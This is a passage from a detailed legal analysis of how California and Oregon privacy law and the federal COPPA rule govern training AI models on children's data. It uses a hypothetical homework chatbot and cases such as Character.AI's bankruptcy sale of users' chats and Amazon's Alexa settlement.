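The company might not need to ask for consent if it announces at sign-up that it trains AI on pupils' answers. A prominent, specific notice changes what people expect, and training might then become one of the original purposes. A sentence deep in a privacy policy would change expectations much less. It is also unclear whose expectations count. The regulation refers to the consumers whose data the business collects, which on one reading means that a company with young users must consider what a child would expect. The British children who clicked through data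 agreements to reach a game had probably formed no expectation about model training. The company could reply that the test is what is reasonable to expect, not what a particular child had in mind.

A company that decides to train on old answers must do more than update its policy. The regulations require a new notice for an incompatible purpose, and they also require the new processing to meet the rest of section 7002, including consent.

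Even with consent, the company's use of the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, which depends on the minimum data the purpose requires, the possible harm and the safeguards. Training a model to explain fractions may require the children's wrong answers, but it hardly requires their names or what the girl told the chatbot about her brother's illness.

### Who would give the consent?

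Section 7002 doesn't mention age. The CCPA's definition of consent, reprinted in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025), allows a legal guardian to consent on a consumer's behalf but doesn't specify when the guardian must. The rules for verifying that an adult is a child's parent apply to consent for selling or sharing data, not to consent for AI training.

Read literally, the CCPA might let a 10-year-old agree to AI training on her own data, although it doesn't let her authorize a sale. A regulator could answer that her consent isn't "informed", which the CCPA's definition of consent also requires. This gap matters less because COPPA separately requires a parent's consent before a company collects her data.

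The 14-year-old would decide for himself whether to consent. The company would have to ask about a "narrowly defined particular purpose", so a request to use his data "to improve our AI" is probably too vague. He could generally withdraw his consent at any time.

### Sensitive data and the right to limit

Since 1 January 2026, California's regulations have treated all of a person's data as sensitive if the company knows they are under 16. The statute's list of sensitive data doesn't mention children, so this protection comes from the agency's rule.

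In Oregon, a company needs consent to process sensitive data. California instead gives consumers the right to limit a business's use of their sensitive data to certain purposes, such as providing the service they asked for. Until a consumer makes that request, the business may continue other uses that section 7002 allows. Because this is an opt-out, the new status doesn't create a general requirement to get consent before training on children's data.

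The request should be easy to make. A business that uses sensitive data for other purposes online must offer a form through a link, and it can't make the person open an account or formally verify their identity. It has 15 business days to stop the restricted uses and must tell its service providers to stop too. It must then generally wait at least a year before asking the person to reconsider. Section 7027, which contains these rules, doesn't mention parents, though in practice the girl's father could probably submit the form for her. He would have to know about the link first, which is a common problem with opt-outs.

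Several exceptions narrow the right further, and two of them could cover a good deal of AI training.

Under section 7027(m)(7), a business may use sensitive data to maintain the quality or safety of its products and to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" a service it owns or controls. The agency's example is a car rental company that uses customers' driver's licenses to test whether its software reads them accurately. Training the homework chatbot on the boy's questions so that it explains fractions better seems to fit this exception. The exception may not cover building the new product for schools, because a company can improve only a service that already exists, and the rental company was testing software that it used in its own rentals. The chatbot company might argue that the exception still applies because it will own the new service.

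Section 7027(m)(8) exempts processing from the right to limit if it is not "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". In the agency's example, a website has a search box for health articles and uses what people type only to run the search. A developer could argue that training a language model also qualifies, because its purpose is to teach the model to predict text, not to find out whether a particular child is anxious or good at algebra. If that argument is right, much language-model training falls outside the right to limit, even when the training data consists of children's private messages.

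Under this reading, the company would need a different exception for a small model that estimates which pupils are falling behind, because that model infers characteristics. Oddly, the company might need nothing more to train a large language model on every word those pupils typed. The argument would weaken if the company labeled the chats by each pupil's ability before training, or planned to use the model to profile its users. No example in the section involves training a language model, so the reading remains untested.

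Both exceptions require the use to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and section 7002 still applies. If the company used the boy's chats to train an unrelated model, it might not have to honor a request to limit, but it would still need his consent because the purpose is incompatible.

### Risk assessments

The sensitive status of children's data has a clearer effect on risk assessments. Section 7150 requires a business to assess the risks before it begins certain kinds of processing, including processing sensitive data. The homework company must therefore do an assessment before it trains a model on the data of pupils it knows are under 16. The rule also applies to processing that doesn't involve AI. One of the agency's examples is a toy seller that collects children's names, addresses and birthdays on paper forms to mail them coupons.

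Section 7150 also lists AI training, but only for some systems. It covers training technology that will make significant decisions about people, such as admitting them to an academic program, with little or no human involvement. It also covers training systems that recognize faces or emotions, verify identity, or profile people by their bodies. The homework company has to assess its chatbot that explains fractions because the chatbot uses children's data, even though that kind of system isn't on the list.

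In the assessment, the company must state a specific purpose, and "to improve our services" is too general. It must also identify the minimum data it needs, the benefits, the harms to privacy and any safeguards. The agency describes the goal as restricting or prohibiting the processing if the risks outweigh the benefits, but the company itself decides whether they do. It may consult outside groups, but it isn't required to ask the children or their parents.

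The company has until 31 December 2027 to complete the assessment for training that began before 2026 and is still going on. It must send the agency basic information about its 2026 and 2027 assessments by 1 April 2028. The agency and the Attorney General can also demand a full report at any time, which the company must produce within 30 days. A careful company might leave children's chats out of its training data because of its assessment, but the assessment is no substitute for consent because a family that objects has no say in the result.

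### Oregon's guidance on AI training

In its December 2024 guidance, the Oregon Department of Justice says that developers who use personal data to train AI must clearly disclose this in a privacy notice. They need "explicit consent" before they use sensitive data to develop or train a model. They also can't make old data available for training by changing a privacy notice or terms of use later, and must get affirmative consent for any new or secondary use.

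The statute supports most of this, but the guidance is stricter on new purposes. Under the statute, a company needs no consent for a new purpose that is necessary for and compatible with the purposes in its privacy notice, unless the data is sensitive. The Oregon Legislative Assembly kept this wording in House Bill 2008, and the department's FAQs for businesses match the statute on this point.

Now suppose the brother and sister live in Portland. Because the girl is 10, all her data is sensitive, and a company that knows her age needs a parent's consent before it trains on her answers about fractions. It needs that consent even if the model only picks exercises for the app and the company disclosed the training from the start. Her father can give consent because the 2026 bans don't cover training as such.

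Her brother is 14, so his age alone does not make his answers sensitive. If the privacy notice said when he typed his answers that the company trains models on pupils' answers, the company probably needs no consent from him or his parents. If the notice mentioned only homework help, the company would need his consent to train an unrelated model on them. It could argue that training a better exercise picker is compatible with homework help, though under the guidance's wording it should ask for his consent to that too.

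A broadly worded notice helps a company more in Oregon than in California, because Oregon's test for new purposes starts from what the company wrote, while California's starts from what people would expect. But Oregon still lets a company collect only data that is adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for the purposes it lists.

The boy's chats are a bigger problem for the company than his answers. The company needs his consent to train on any message that reveals something sensitive, such as his religion or mental health, and finding every such message among millions will be hard. The company could filter the chats, but it would miss some sensitive messages and risk training on them without consent. To avoid that risk, it could ask every teenager for consent or leave teenagers' chats out altogether.

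The guidance warns that a buyer of data may be a controller too, which matters for data sold before the ban. Suppose the boy agreed in November 2025 to the sale of his answers, and an AI developer bought them that month. The later ban didn't undo the sale. But if the developer is a controller, it needs its own basis for training on the answers in 2026, including consent for anything sensitive. The boy has probably never heard of the developer or seen its privacy notice.

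### How much weight does the guidance have?

The department's legal staff wrote the guidance to help businesses and said that it was not legal advice for any specific situation. It isn't a regulation, and a court could disagree with it. Still, companies have reason to take it seriously because it gives the views of the Attorney General's office, which is the only office that can enforce the OCPA.

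Ellen Rosenblum, then Attorney General, issued the 2024 guidance a year before the bans on selling under-16s' data took effect. No later guidance on AI seems to have replaced it. The department's FAQs, since revised to include the 2026 bans, still direct businesses to the 2024 document.

An exemption in the OCPA could undercut the guidance, which doesn't discuss it. Under its scope provision, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the act does not prohibit a company from "conducting internal research to develop, improve or repair products, services or technology". Training a model is a way of developing technology, so the exemption, read literally, could let the homework company train on the girl's answers without her father's consent, at least under the OCPA.

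The internal research exemption requires that the processing be adequate, relevant, proportionate and reasonably necessary for the research, and a company that relies on it must prove that it qualifies. "Internal research" probably does not include training a model that the company then releases to the public. A company that trains an experimental model to learn whether children's wrong answers reveal common misunderstandings seems to be doing research, but once the model runs in a commercial app, the company is using the data to make a product.

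If the exemption covered all AI training, the consent rule for sensitive data would barely restrict AI developers, and the Attorney General's advice on explicit consent would be wrong in almost every case. A court would therefore have reason to read the exemption more narrowly. But the legislature wrote "develop" alongside "improve or repair", and a company could fairly say that the department has never explained what "develop" covers.

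The same provision exempts "assisting another controller" with any of the listed activities. A company might argue that this lets it pass children's chats to an AI developer for the developer's internal research, even for payment. That argument is doubtful because it would defeat the ban on sales where an AI developer is most likely to be the buyer.

The table shows how these rules apply to the homework company's own training, assuming that the company knows both children's ages, the answers reveal nothing sensitive apart from age, and Oregon's research exemption does not apply. COPPA adds further requirements.

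| Model | California, both children | Oregon, age 10 | Oregon, age 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise picker for the app, disclosed at sign-up | Probably no consent | Parent's consent | Probably no consent |
| Tutoring product for schools, disclosed at sign-up | Uncertain; depends on how clear the notice was | Parent's consent | Probably no consent |
| Tutoring product for schools, announced later | Uncertain; depends on the link with the app | Parent's consent | Teenager's consent, according to the guidance |
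| Unrelated hiring software, announced later | Consent | Parent's consent | Teenager's consent |

### Children's data on the public web

Developers also train models on text and images they collect from the web. Both states exclude much of this material from the definition of personal data. The rules on purposes, sensitive data and sales don't apply to excluded material, regardless of the child's age or whether the developer knew it.

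In 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding photographs of Brazilian and Australian children in LAION-5B, a public data set of links to billions of captioned web images. Developers had used the data set to train image generators. Some captions or web addresses gave the children's names. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the data set, agreed to remove the links that Human Rights Watch had identified. Removing the links could keep later users from downloading those photographs through the data set, but it could not change models that developers had already trained.

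The state laws may treat publicly posted photographs of children differently. Oregon's law excludes data that a company reasonably understood to have been lawfully made public "by a consumer". Suppose a mother in Oregon posts a picture of her nine-year-old son on a public family blog, with his name in the caption. She is a consumer because she lives in Oregon, so on a plain reading her post is enough to exclude the picture from the law.

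California's equivalent refers to information made public "by the consumer", which seems to mean the person in the picture, and the boy didn't post the picture. California also excludes information that the consumer disclosed to someone who then made it available, if the consumer didn't restrict the audience. A developer would have to argue that the boy "disclosed" his appearance to his mother, which strains the word. Both states also exclude information from "widely distributed media", but neither defines the term. A newspaper's website surely qualifies, but a blog with 20 readers probably doesn't, even though anyone can open it.

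If the picture remains personal data in California, the developer would need consent under section 7002, because the family has no relationship with the developer and would hardly expect the picture to help train an image generator. The developer has no practical way to ask for that consent, so the dispute over web data is mostly about whether the exclusion applies.

A child's own posts are easier to classify. If a 13-year-old posts a video that anyone can watch, both states' exclusions for public information appear to cover it, because neither sets a minimum age for making something public. If only approved friends can see a photograph, a developer who gets past that restriction could not reasonably treat the photograph as public.

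California doesn't treat publicly available information as personal data, but this exclusion doesn't cover biometric information that a business collects without a person's knowledge. Pictures of faces count as biometric information when someone uses them, or intends to use them, to establish identity. A company that collects children's public photographs to train facial recognition may therefore be handling personal data, while a company that uses the same photographs to train an image generator may not be.

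Senator Aisha Wahab tried to narrow California's exclusion with SB 435. According to the California Legislature's digest, the bill as amended in June 2026 would have deleted the category for information passed on by someone else. It would also have removed the protection for a business with a "reasonable basis to believe" information was lawfully public. A developer that mistook a private photograph for a public one could no longer have relied on its good faith.

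An earlier version of the bill would instead have removed the provision under which sensitive data loses its protection once it is public. That might have mattered more for children, because the agency now classes the data of children known to be under 16 as sensitive. But other parts of the statute and the agency's regulations also exclude public information, so it is unclear how much this change would have achieved by itself. An Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, and the exclusion remains unchanged.

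### Personal data inside a model

If a company trains a model on a child's messages without the required consent, deleting the messages may not fix the problem, because the model may have retained some of their content.

California addressed this possibility in AB 1008, which added AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" to the formats in which personal information can exist. The law doesn't make every model trained on personal data into personal data. If the homework chatbot has learned from thousands of pupils that children often add denominators together, that pattern isn't information about any one of them. But if a user can get the chatbot to produce the girl's name together with her brother's illness, the company holds her personal data in the model as well as in the chat log.

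Californians can ask a business to delete the personal data it has collected from them, and a parent can ask for a child under 13. AB 1008 implies that such a request can reach a model, but the definition doesn't specify how the company should respond. The company has roughly four options:

- delete the chats and leave the model as it is;
- add a filter that blocks the girl's details from the model's output;
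- adjust the model so that it no longer produces them;
- discard the model and train a new one without her chats.

Deleting the chats keeps them out of the next model but doesn't change the current one. A filter might be enough under AB 1008, because the law refers to an AI "system". If the filter is part of the system and works reliably, the company could argue that the system can no longer output her data. But her data may still be in the underlying model, and would become available again if someone removed or bypassed the filter. Adjusting the model raises a similar doubt, because the company has to show that the details are gone and not just harder to extract. Retraining is the surest remedy and usually the most expensive.

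The company might object that it can't retrain a large model whenever one family asks. California's regulations define "disproportionate effort" by comparing the time and resources needed to respond to a request with the likely effect on the consumer of not responding. Under that test, retraining might be justified if a model repeats a child's account of self-harm, but would hardly be justified by a stray reference to a pupil's favorite color. It isn't clear that disproportionate effort excuses a company from deleting data in a model at all, and a company that never set up adequate procedures for handling requests can't rely on it.

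Oregon has no equivalent of California's AB 1008. But its definition of personal data, as reproduced by Public.Law, includes "derived data" that someone could reasonably link to a consumer. A model that reproduces a child's details might fit that definition. The Oregon Department of Justice says only that companies must consider how to respect deletion rights when they use AI models.

The same difficulty arises when a parent withdraws consent in Oregon. If the girl's father agrees to training and then changes his mind, the company must stop processing her data within 15 days. It can leave her answers out of future training, but whether it must also stop running a model already trained on them probably depends on whether the model still contains anything someone could link to her.

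### The Character.AI chats

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play invented characters, has brought several of these questions before a court. The company planned to auction its platform and private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The auction was set for 1 December 2026, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The initial bidder offered $10 million in cash, and the proposed agreement did not limit how the bidder could use the chats after the sale.

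Character.AI trains its models on users' interactions, and this data may contain personal information, according to the company's published policy on training data, which Jones (2026) describes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that the company used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, hid that it did so, and lacked verifiable parental consent for children under 13.

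Such a policy helps a company only if it is consistent with what users were told elsewhere. When two consumer groups tested the service, a chatbot posing as a therapist told the tester that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". Under California's test, a 14-year-old given that assurance could reasonably expect the company not to train a commercial model on the conversation, whatever the policy said. The company might argue that its actual disclosure is the written policy and that users know the characters are fictional. That argument is weaker when the user is a child and the character claims to be a therapist.

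The attorneys general of California and Oregon joined a coalition of 42 that opposed the sale of Character.AI users' private chats. California objected that the chats would be sold without safeguards for the people who wrote them (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). One of Oregon's concerns was that the buyer would have no obligation to honor users' deletion requests (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026).

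The coalition of states argued in court that state law bars the company from selling users' personal data, particularly chats that users wrote as minors. Exceptions for bankruptcy transfers in the California and Oregon privacy statutes make that argument harder to sustain. California's exception requires the buyer to use the data consistently with the CCPA, so the state could object to an agreement that lets the buyer use the data however it likes. Oregon's exception has no such condition, so an objection there may have to rest on other consumer protection laws.

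Jones reports that the states also asked the court to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data. They cited earlier cases in which the FTC made companies destroy models built from improperly obtained data. Jones argues that deleting minors' chats would not prove that the models no longer reflected those chats, and would leave the company with the commercial benefit.

Destroying a model also removes what it learned from adults and from data the company was entitled to use. A narrower remedy would require knowing which models learned from which chats. Character.AI may have that information. According to the states' filings, it told the proposed buyer that it had kept records showing, in material respects, where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents and policies applied to that data.

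## What does federal law require for children under 13?

California's opt-in and Oregon's ban on sales put few limits on a company's own use of children's data. COPPA applies earlier, when a company collects a young child's data online, so it also governs the company's own use of that data. An operator (the company that runs a website or online service) generally needs a parent's consent to collect answers from a child under 13, train a model on them or pass them to anyone else.

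On 22 April 2025, the FTC (2025) published its first amendments to the COPPA rule since 2013. They took effect that June, and operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. EMARKETER's *As COPPA tightens children's data rules, marketers turn to context* (2026) mistakenly gives the compliance deadline as the date the amendments took effect.

### Data that comes from the child

COPPA covers personal data that an operator collects online from a child. Collecting includes asking for data, tracking a child's activity and letting her post data publicly. The rule's list of personal data includes names, device identifiers, photographs and recordings of a child's voice, and the 2025 amendments added biometric identifiers such as voiceprints and facial templates. Anything else a child reveals about herself or her parents also counts as personal data once the operator combines it with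 an item on the list. For example, a child's wrong answers about fractions are personal data if a homework app stores them with her name.

COPPA covers only data collected online from a child, while the state laws generally protect data about a resident wherever the company got it. COPPA doesn't stop an AI developer from copying the nine-year-old's photograph from his mother's blog, because the photograph came from an adult. It also doesn't cover a birthday that a child writes on a paper form, because nobody collected it online.

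The FTC applied the same limit to inferences. Consumer Reports had asked it to cover the inferences about children that companies use to sort people for marketing, but the FTC replied that the statute doesn't cover inferences drawn from sources other than the child. It is less clear whether the statute covers an inference from a child's own answers, such as a prediction that the child will struggle with algebra.

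It is also unclear whether the rule covers a child's own public posts. If a 10-year-old posts a video on a public platform and an AI developer copies it, the developer could argue that it collected the video from the platform rather than from the child. The rule defines collection as gathering data from a child "by any means", which gives a regulator some room to disagree. Even then, the rule would apply only if the developer ran a service directed to children or knew that the data came from a child.

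COPPA does not apply to nonprofits that are exempt from the FTC Act, the agency's main consumer protection law. A tutoring charity that Oregon's law covers may therefore have no direct federal duties.

### From the first notice to deletion

Suppose the 10-year-old girl signs up for the homework app. The company may first collect her name and her father's email address solely to ask for his consent. If he doesn't reply within a reasonable time, it must delete both.

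The company must send the parent a direct notice of what data it intends to collect and how it intends to use it. If the company discloses data to third parties, the notice must identify them by name or specific category and give the purpose of the disclosure. The notice must also link to a fuller online notice, which must give both the names and the categories of the third parties.

The father then consents by a method reasonably designed to ensure that he is the parent. The company may not collect the girl's answers until he does. It also needs new consent for any material change in its practices. If the notice mentioned only homework help, training a model on her answers would probably count as a material change. But the FTC says an operator probably would not need new consent to add a company to a category of recipients it has already disclosed.

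After consenting, the father can review what the company has collected, refuse further use and have the data deleted. If he refuses further use, the company may close the girl's account. The company cannot require her to provide more data than an activity reasonably needs, and the FTC says this limit applies even if a parent has agreed to the extra collection. An app that made her record her voice before she could do written exercises would probably violate this limit.

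The company must also have a written security program suited to its size and the data's sensitivity. Before it gives a child's data to another company, it must take reasonable steps to check that the recipient can protect the data, and must get written assurance that it will.

The FTC proposed an exception letting schools authorize some data collection in place of parents. It left this out of the final amendments because the Department of Education was planning to change the federal rules on student records. The FTC's existing guidance still applies to classroom apps.

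### A separate choice about disclosure

Under COPPA, disclosure includes any transfer of a child's data to a third party, paid or unpaid. California law lets a company give chat logs to an AI developer without consent if it gets nothing in return, but COPPA closes that gap for children under 13.

Operators already had to let parents agree to the collection and use of data without agreeing to its disclosure. The amended rule also requires separate verifiable parental consent for disclosure, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. A parent can accept the collection that a game or education app needs but refuse sharing for targeted advertising (Nordqvist, 2026, *US children’s privacy rule separates ad data sharing from consent to use*).

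The FTC considers a disclosure integral if it is necessary to provide the product or service the consumer asked for. Consumer Reports gave the example of a video game platform that has to send a player's data to another company to load that company's virtual world. The FTC declined to list integral disclosures because they vary by service.

An operator may ask for the separate consent during sign-up or later, such as when a child first tries a feature that sends data elsewhere. Either way, the parent must take an affirmative step distinct from the consent to collection and use, so one "I agree" button for everything is not enough. The FTC said its rule had long barred operators from making access to the service depend on this consent, so it removed a proposed sentence restating the ban, which it said might cause confusion.

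Some critics thought the second consent was redundant because parents could already refuse disclosure. Others predicted "consent fatigue", in which parents who face too many requests approve them without reading. In the experiment, nearly all parents who failed a quiz on a privacy policy consented anyway, which gives that worry some support. But the separate request protects a child whose parent ignores it, because the company may run the app but not disclose the child's data.

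### New ways to verify a parent

The amendments added three methods to the rule's list of ways to get consent. The FTC had already approved the first two, in 2013 and 2015:

- The parent answers multiple-choice questions that are too hard for a child of 12 or younger in the household.
- The parent submits photo identification and a picture of their face. Software compares the two, trained staff confirm the match, and the operator promptly deletes both images.
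- The parent replies to a text message, and the operator confirms the consent with a second text, a letter or a phone call.

Operators can get parental consent by text message only if they don't disclose children's data, because a child could easily answer on a parent's phone. The same restriction applies to an older method that uses email. A company that wants to license children's data to an AI developer therefore needs a stronger check that the person consenting is the parent.

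The FTC also now lets an operator verify a parent with a credit or debit card without charging the card. PRIVO, which runs an FTC-approved compliance program for children's services, called this "a step backwards" and said that children increasingly have debit cards. The FTC replied that PRIVO had given no data showing that children under 13 have them.

California still accepts the card method only with a payment. It does not list the three new federal methods, but a face match that satisfies COPPA would probably be reasonable there too. A text message is probably not enough to get consent for a sale, because the FTC considers it too weak for any disclosure.

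### The FTC's position on AI training

Two advocacy groups, Common Sense Media and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argued that disclosing a child's data to develop AI should never count as integral to a service. The FTC agreed, writing in the Federal Register that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies, are not integral" to a service and require consent. It took the same view of disclosures for payment and for advertising.

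The FTC made this statement in its explanation of the amendments, not in the rule itself, which doesn't mention AI. A court could interpret "integral" differently, although it is hard to see how a homework app would need to give an outside developer training data to help a child with fractions.

The FTC's statement is about disclosure to third parties. A homework company that trains its own model on the girl's answers does not disclose them to a third party, so it does not need the separate consent. It still needs the ordinary consent, because training is a use of her data, and the direct notice must describe that use.

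As a result, the girl's father can let her use the app without letting an outside developer train on her answers, but COPPA does not expressly give him the same choice about the company's own training. If he objects to that training, he may have to keep her off the app. He has a better argument if the company collects some information solely for training, because she doesn't need to provide it to do her homework.

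Common Sense Media also wanted the FTC to say that companies should aggregate most, if not all, children's data used in machine learning and remove identifying details from it. The FTC did not adopt this, saying that whether an operator's collection is reasonably necessary depends on the facts.

### Does improving a product require consent?

COPPA has an exception for what the rule calls "support for the internal operations" of a service. This support includes maintaining and analyzing the service, personalizing its content, protecting its security and showing advertisements based on a page's content. In 2024 the FTC said that product improvement also counts as such support.

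The exception applies only if the operator collects a persistent identifier, such as a device number, "and no other personal information". The homework company would not need parents' consent to use device numbers to find out how often the geometry lesson crashes. But it could not rely on this exception to train a model on children's names, voice recordings or chats, even if the model improved its product.

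Records of what children tap are harder to classify. Information from a child becomes personal data when the operator combines it with an identifier, so a history of wrong answers attached to a device number seems to be more than an identifier alone. Yet the exception expressly allows personalization, which would be nearly impossible without a history of this kind. The game company Epic Games and a video game trade group asked the FTC to exempt information that operators combine with an identifier solely for internal operations. The FTC did not change the definition, so it is uncertain whether training a model on these histories requires consent.

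An operator that uses the exception must now describe the internal operations in its online notice. It must also explain how it prevents other uses of the identifier, such as targeted advertising, though the FTC accepts general descriptions.

A vendor that uses the data only to support internal operations is not a third party, so sending it data is not a disclosure. Suppose the homework company's chatbot vendor trains a model that runs only in the homework app. The company could call this product improvement, and the father's ordinary consent would then be enough. If the vendor also uses the girl's chats to train a model it sells to others, it is a third party, and the company needs separate consent. The argument that ordinary consent covers the app-only model is untested, and a regulator might reply that the FTC's statement on AI training covers both cases.

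### How long can a company keep the data?

An operator may keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes it was collected for. The amended rule adds an express ban on keeping it indefinitely. Operators must also publish a retention policy that states why they collect the data, the business need for keeping it and a timeframe for deleting it.

Some companies wanted exceptions for game scores and lifetime subscriptions, but the FTC refused. It said operators could instead keep data for a specific period after a child last uses the service, if they have a business need and disclose the period.

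The FTC proposed to bar operators from keeping data for "any secondary purpose". The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked whether improving products would count as a secondary purpose. The FTC dropped the phrase and explained that an operator may collect data for several purposes, including improving its service, as long as its online notice lists them. With a parent's consent, the homework company can therefore keep the girl's answers for a limited time to train a system that picks better exercises.

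Under the rule, deleting data means removing it so that nobody can retrieve it in the normal course of business. The definition doesn't mention models, so, as with state law, it's unclear whether the girl's data counts as deleted if a model can still repeat what she typed. The FTC has dealt with models through orders in individual cases.

### The Alexa recordings

The main precedent on keeping children's data to improve AI is a 2023 case about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When someone speaks to an Alexa device, Amazon saves a recording of the request and transcribes it, according to the Justice Department. The FTC's *Complaint for a Civil Case* (2023) alleged that until September 2019 Amazon kept children's recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless a parent deleted them.

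The FTC said Amazon kept transcripts of Alexa users' recordings in a form it could use for product development, and failed to remove them from all its databases even when parents asked it to. According to EPIC, more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, and Amazon used the data it retained to improve Alexa's algorithm.

The government objected that COPPA lets a company keep recordings only as long as reasonably necessary for the purposes for which it collected them (Fox Business' *Amazon agrees to $25M settlement over Alexa unlawfully storing children's voice recordings*). On that reasoning, improving an algorithm can't justify keeping them forever. A child who asks Alexa for a song provides her voice to get the song played, and that purpose is met within seconds. Improving speech recognition has no natural end, so if it justified keeping a recording, the limit would never apply.

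Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. The proposed settlement also required it to delete some of the children's data and barred it from using that data to train algorithms, according to MediaPost's *FTC Fines Amazon $25M Over Children's Voice Recordings*. Because Amazon settled, the case shows how the FTC interprets the rule but not whether a court would agree.

Under the 2025 amendments, a company could still train on children's voice recordings if it disclosed training as a purpose, got a parent's consent and deleted the recordings on a fixed date. The case against Amazon arose because it kept recordings by default with no end date, and kept transcripts that parents had asked it to delete.

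### One voice clip, three steps

Suppose the 10-year-old girl asks the homework app aloud what a denominator is. The company stores the recording under her name, uses it to train its own speech model, and later licenses the recording to another AI developer for money. The company knows her age and is large enough for both state laws to apply. The table shows what it needs from her father at each step.

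| Step | COPPA | California adds | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the clip and answer her | Consent to collection and use | No further consent | Parent's consent; the COPPA consent should be enough |
| Train the company's own model | The same consent, if the notice disclosed the training; otherwise new consent | No further consent to improve the app's speech feature, probably; consent for an unrelated model | Parent's consent that covers the training |
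| License the clip for cash | Separate consent to disclosure | Parent's opt-in to the sale | Forbidden, even with consent |

Under an exception that the FTC added to the rule in 2025, an operator can collect a recording of a child's voice without parental consent to answer the child's request, as long as it collects no other personal data, uses the recording for nothing else, discloses it to nobody and deletes it immediately after answering. The homework company doesn't qualify because it stores the clip with the girl's name and trains on it.

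Oregon follows a version of COPPA that predates this exception but includes the FTC's earlier guidance, and the FTC had followed a similar policy since 2017. An app that deletes each clip as soon as it has answered the child can therefore argue that it also complies with Oregon's COPPA standard.

At the second step, the type of model matters more in California than under COPPA. If the company trains the app to understand children's speech, it probably needs only the federal consent. If it trains a voice generator for film studios, it also needs consent under California's rule on new purposes.

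The third step requires two more consents in California. COPPA requires one because the company is disclosing the clip for AI training, and the CCPA requires the other because the company is selling it. If the CCPA request names the developer's purpose, the father's answer should also satisfy the rule on new purposes. The company could probably ask for every consent in one session, with a separate choice for each and a second screen to confirm the sale. The California Privacy Protection Agency told the FTC that a single consent to collection, use and disclosure could be a dark pattern under the CCPA.

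In Portland, the father can allow the first two steps but not the third, because his federal consent to disclosure does not lift Oregon's ban on sales. This assumes that COPPA leaves states free to impose such a ban. If the company gave the clip away and got nothing in return, neither state's sales rule would apply, but COPPA would still require his separate consent to the disclosure.

COPPA places weaker limits on the developer that receives the clip. The FTC considered extending the rule to companies that knowingly receive data from a child-directed service without collecting it directly from the service's users, but decided against it. However, it said a company is directly liable if it receives a signal marking data as a child's. The FTC was describing signals in online advertising, but a file labeled "female, age 10" gives a developer much the same information. The FTC also says a third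 party violates the rule if it uses a child's data for an undisclosed purpose. If the notice said only that the developer would train speech recognition, it could not use the clip to clone children's voices.

If the father changes his mind after the homework company has sent the clip to the developer, he can make the company delete its own copy. But the rule gives him that right only against the operator that collected the clip, and it does not expressly require the company to get the developer's copy back.

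## Can states go further than federal law?

COPPA lets a company sell a 10-year-old's voice recording if her parent consents, but Oregon forbids the sale even with consent. Oregon can do this only if federal law doesn't preempt, or override, the state's ban. Congress can preempt state law through an express clause in a statute. Courts also set aside state laws that conflict with federal ones, even without such a clause.

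COPPA expressly bars states from imposing liability on operators for activities it describes, such as collecting a child's data online, if that liability is "inconsistent with the treatment" of those activities under COPPA (15 U.S.C. § 6502(d)).

On a broad reading, any additional state duty is inconsistent with COPPA. On this view, Congress decided what operators owe to children and who enforces it, so a company that meets the federal standard owes nothing more, and an app with users in 50 states can follow one rule. On a narrow reading, a state duty is inconsistent only if it contradicts COPPA or obstructs its aims. Most stricter state rules would survive this reading, because a company can usually obey both laws by following the stricter one.

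### *Jones v. Google*

The leading decision is *Jones v. Google, LLC* (2023), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, Oregon and seven other western states. A group of children, suing through their guardians, alleged that Google had tracked them on YouTube without their parents' consent so that it could show them targeted advertising. They also sued Hasbro, Mattel, the Cartoon Network and other companies with YouTube channels for children, alleging that they attracted children to their channels knowing that Google would track them.

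The FTC had already accused Google and YouTube of similar conduct, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $170 million to settle with the agency and New York State (FTC, 2023). But COPPA doesn't let private individuals sue, so the children sued under the laws of six states, including California. Both sides agreed that the conduct the children alleged would also violate COPPA.

Google argued that the "treatment" of a violation includes how Congress chose to enforce COPPA. COPPA leaves enforcement to the FTC, a few other federal agencies and state attorneys general, who must notify the FTC when they sue. The district court agreed and dismissed the case. Inside Privacy reported that the judge objected to the families being able to sue over conduct COPPA regulates without having to cooperate with the FTC.

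The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal. In earlier cases about other federal statutes, it had read "inconsistent" to mean state requirements that contradict federal ones or obstruct federal objectives. State laws that "supplement" federal law or require the same thing were not inconsistent. The judges didn't think the word "treatment" changed this. Under Google's reading, COPPA would preempt every state claim that protects children's privacy online, and the word "inconsistent" would have no effect.

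Google asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court asked the FTC for its view. The commissioners voted 3–0 to file a brief supporting the panel. In it, the FTC wrote that Congress "did not intend to wholly foreclose state protection of children's online privacy". No judge requested a vote on rehearing, and the panel issued its amended opinion in July 2023.

The court's holding is narrower than some of its reasoning. The court held that COPPA does not bar state claims that are "parallel to, or proscribe the same conduct forbidden by, COPPA". The children sought a remedy for conduct that federal law already prohibited, so the court did not have to decide whether a state can prohibit more. It also asked the FTC only about conduct that violates COPPA. The passages about state laws that supplement federal law support stricter state rules, but another court could treat them as unnecessary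 to the result.

An earlier ruling, *In re Nickelodeon* (2016), was even narrower. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let families sue Viacom for collecting children's data after it had promised not to. The court saw no conflict with COPPA because the claim was about deception.

*Jones v. Google* binds federal trial courts in California and Oregon. State courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. This matters in Oregon because the Attorney General, who alone enforces the OCPA, can do so in state court.

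### California's opt-in for children under 13

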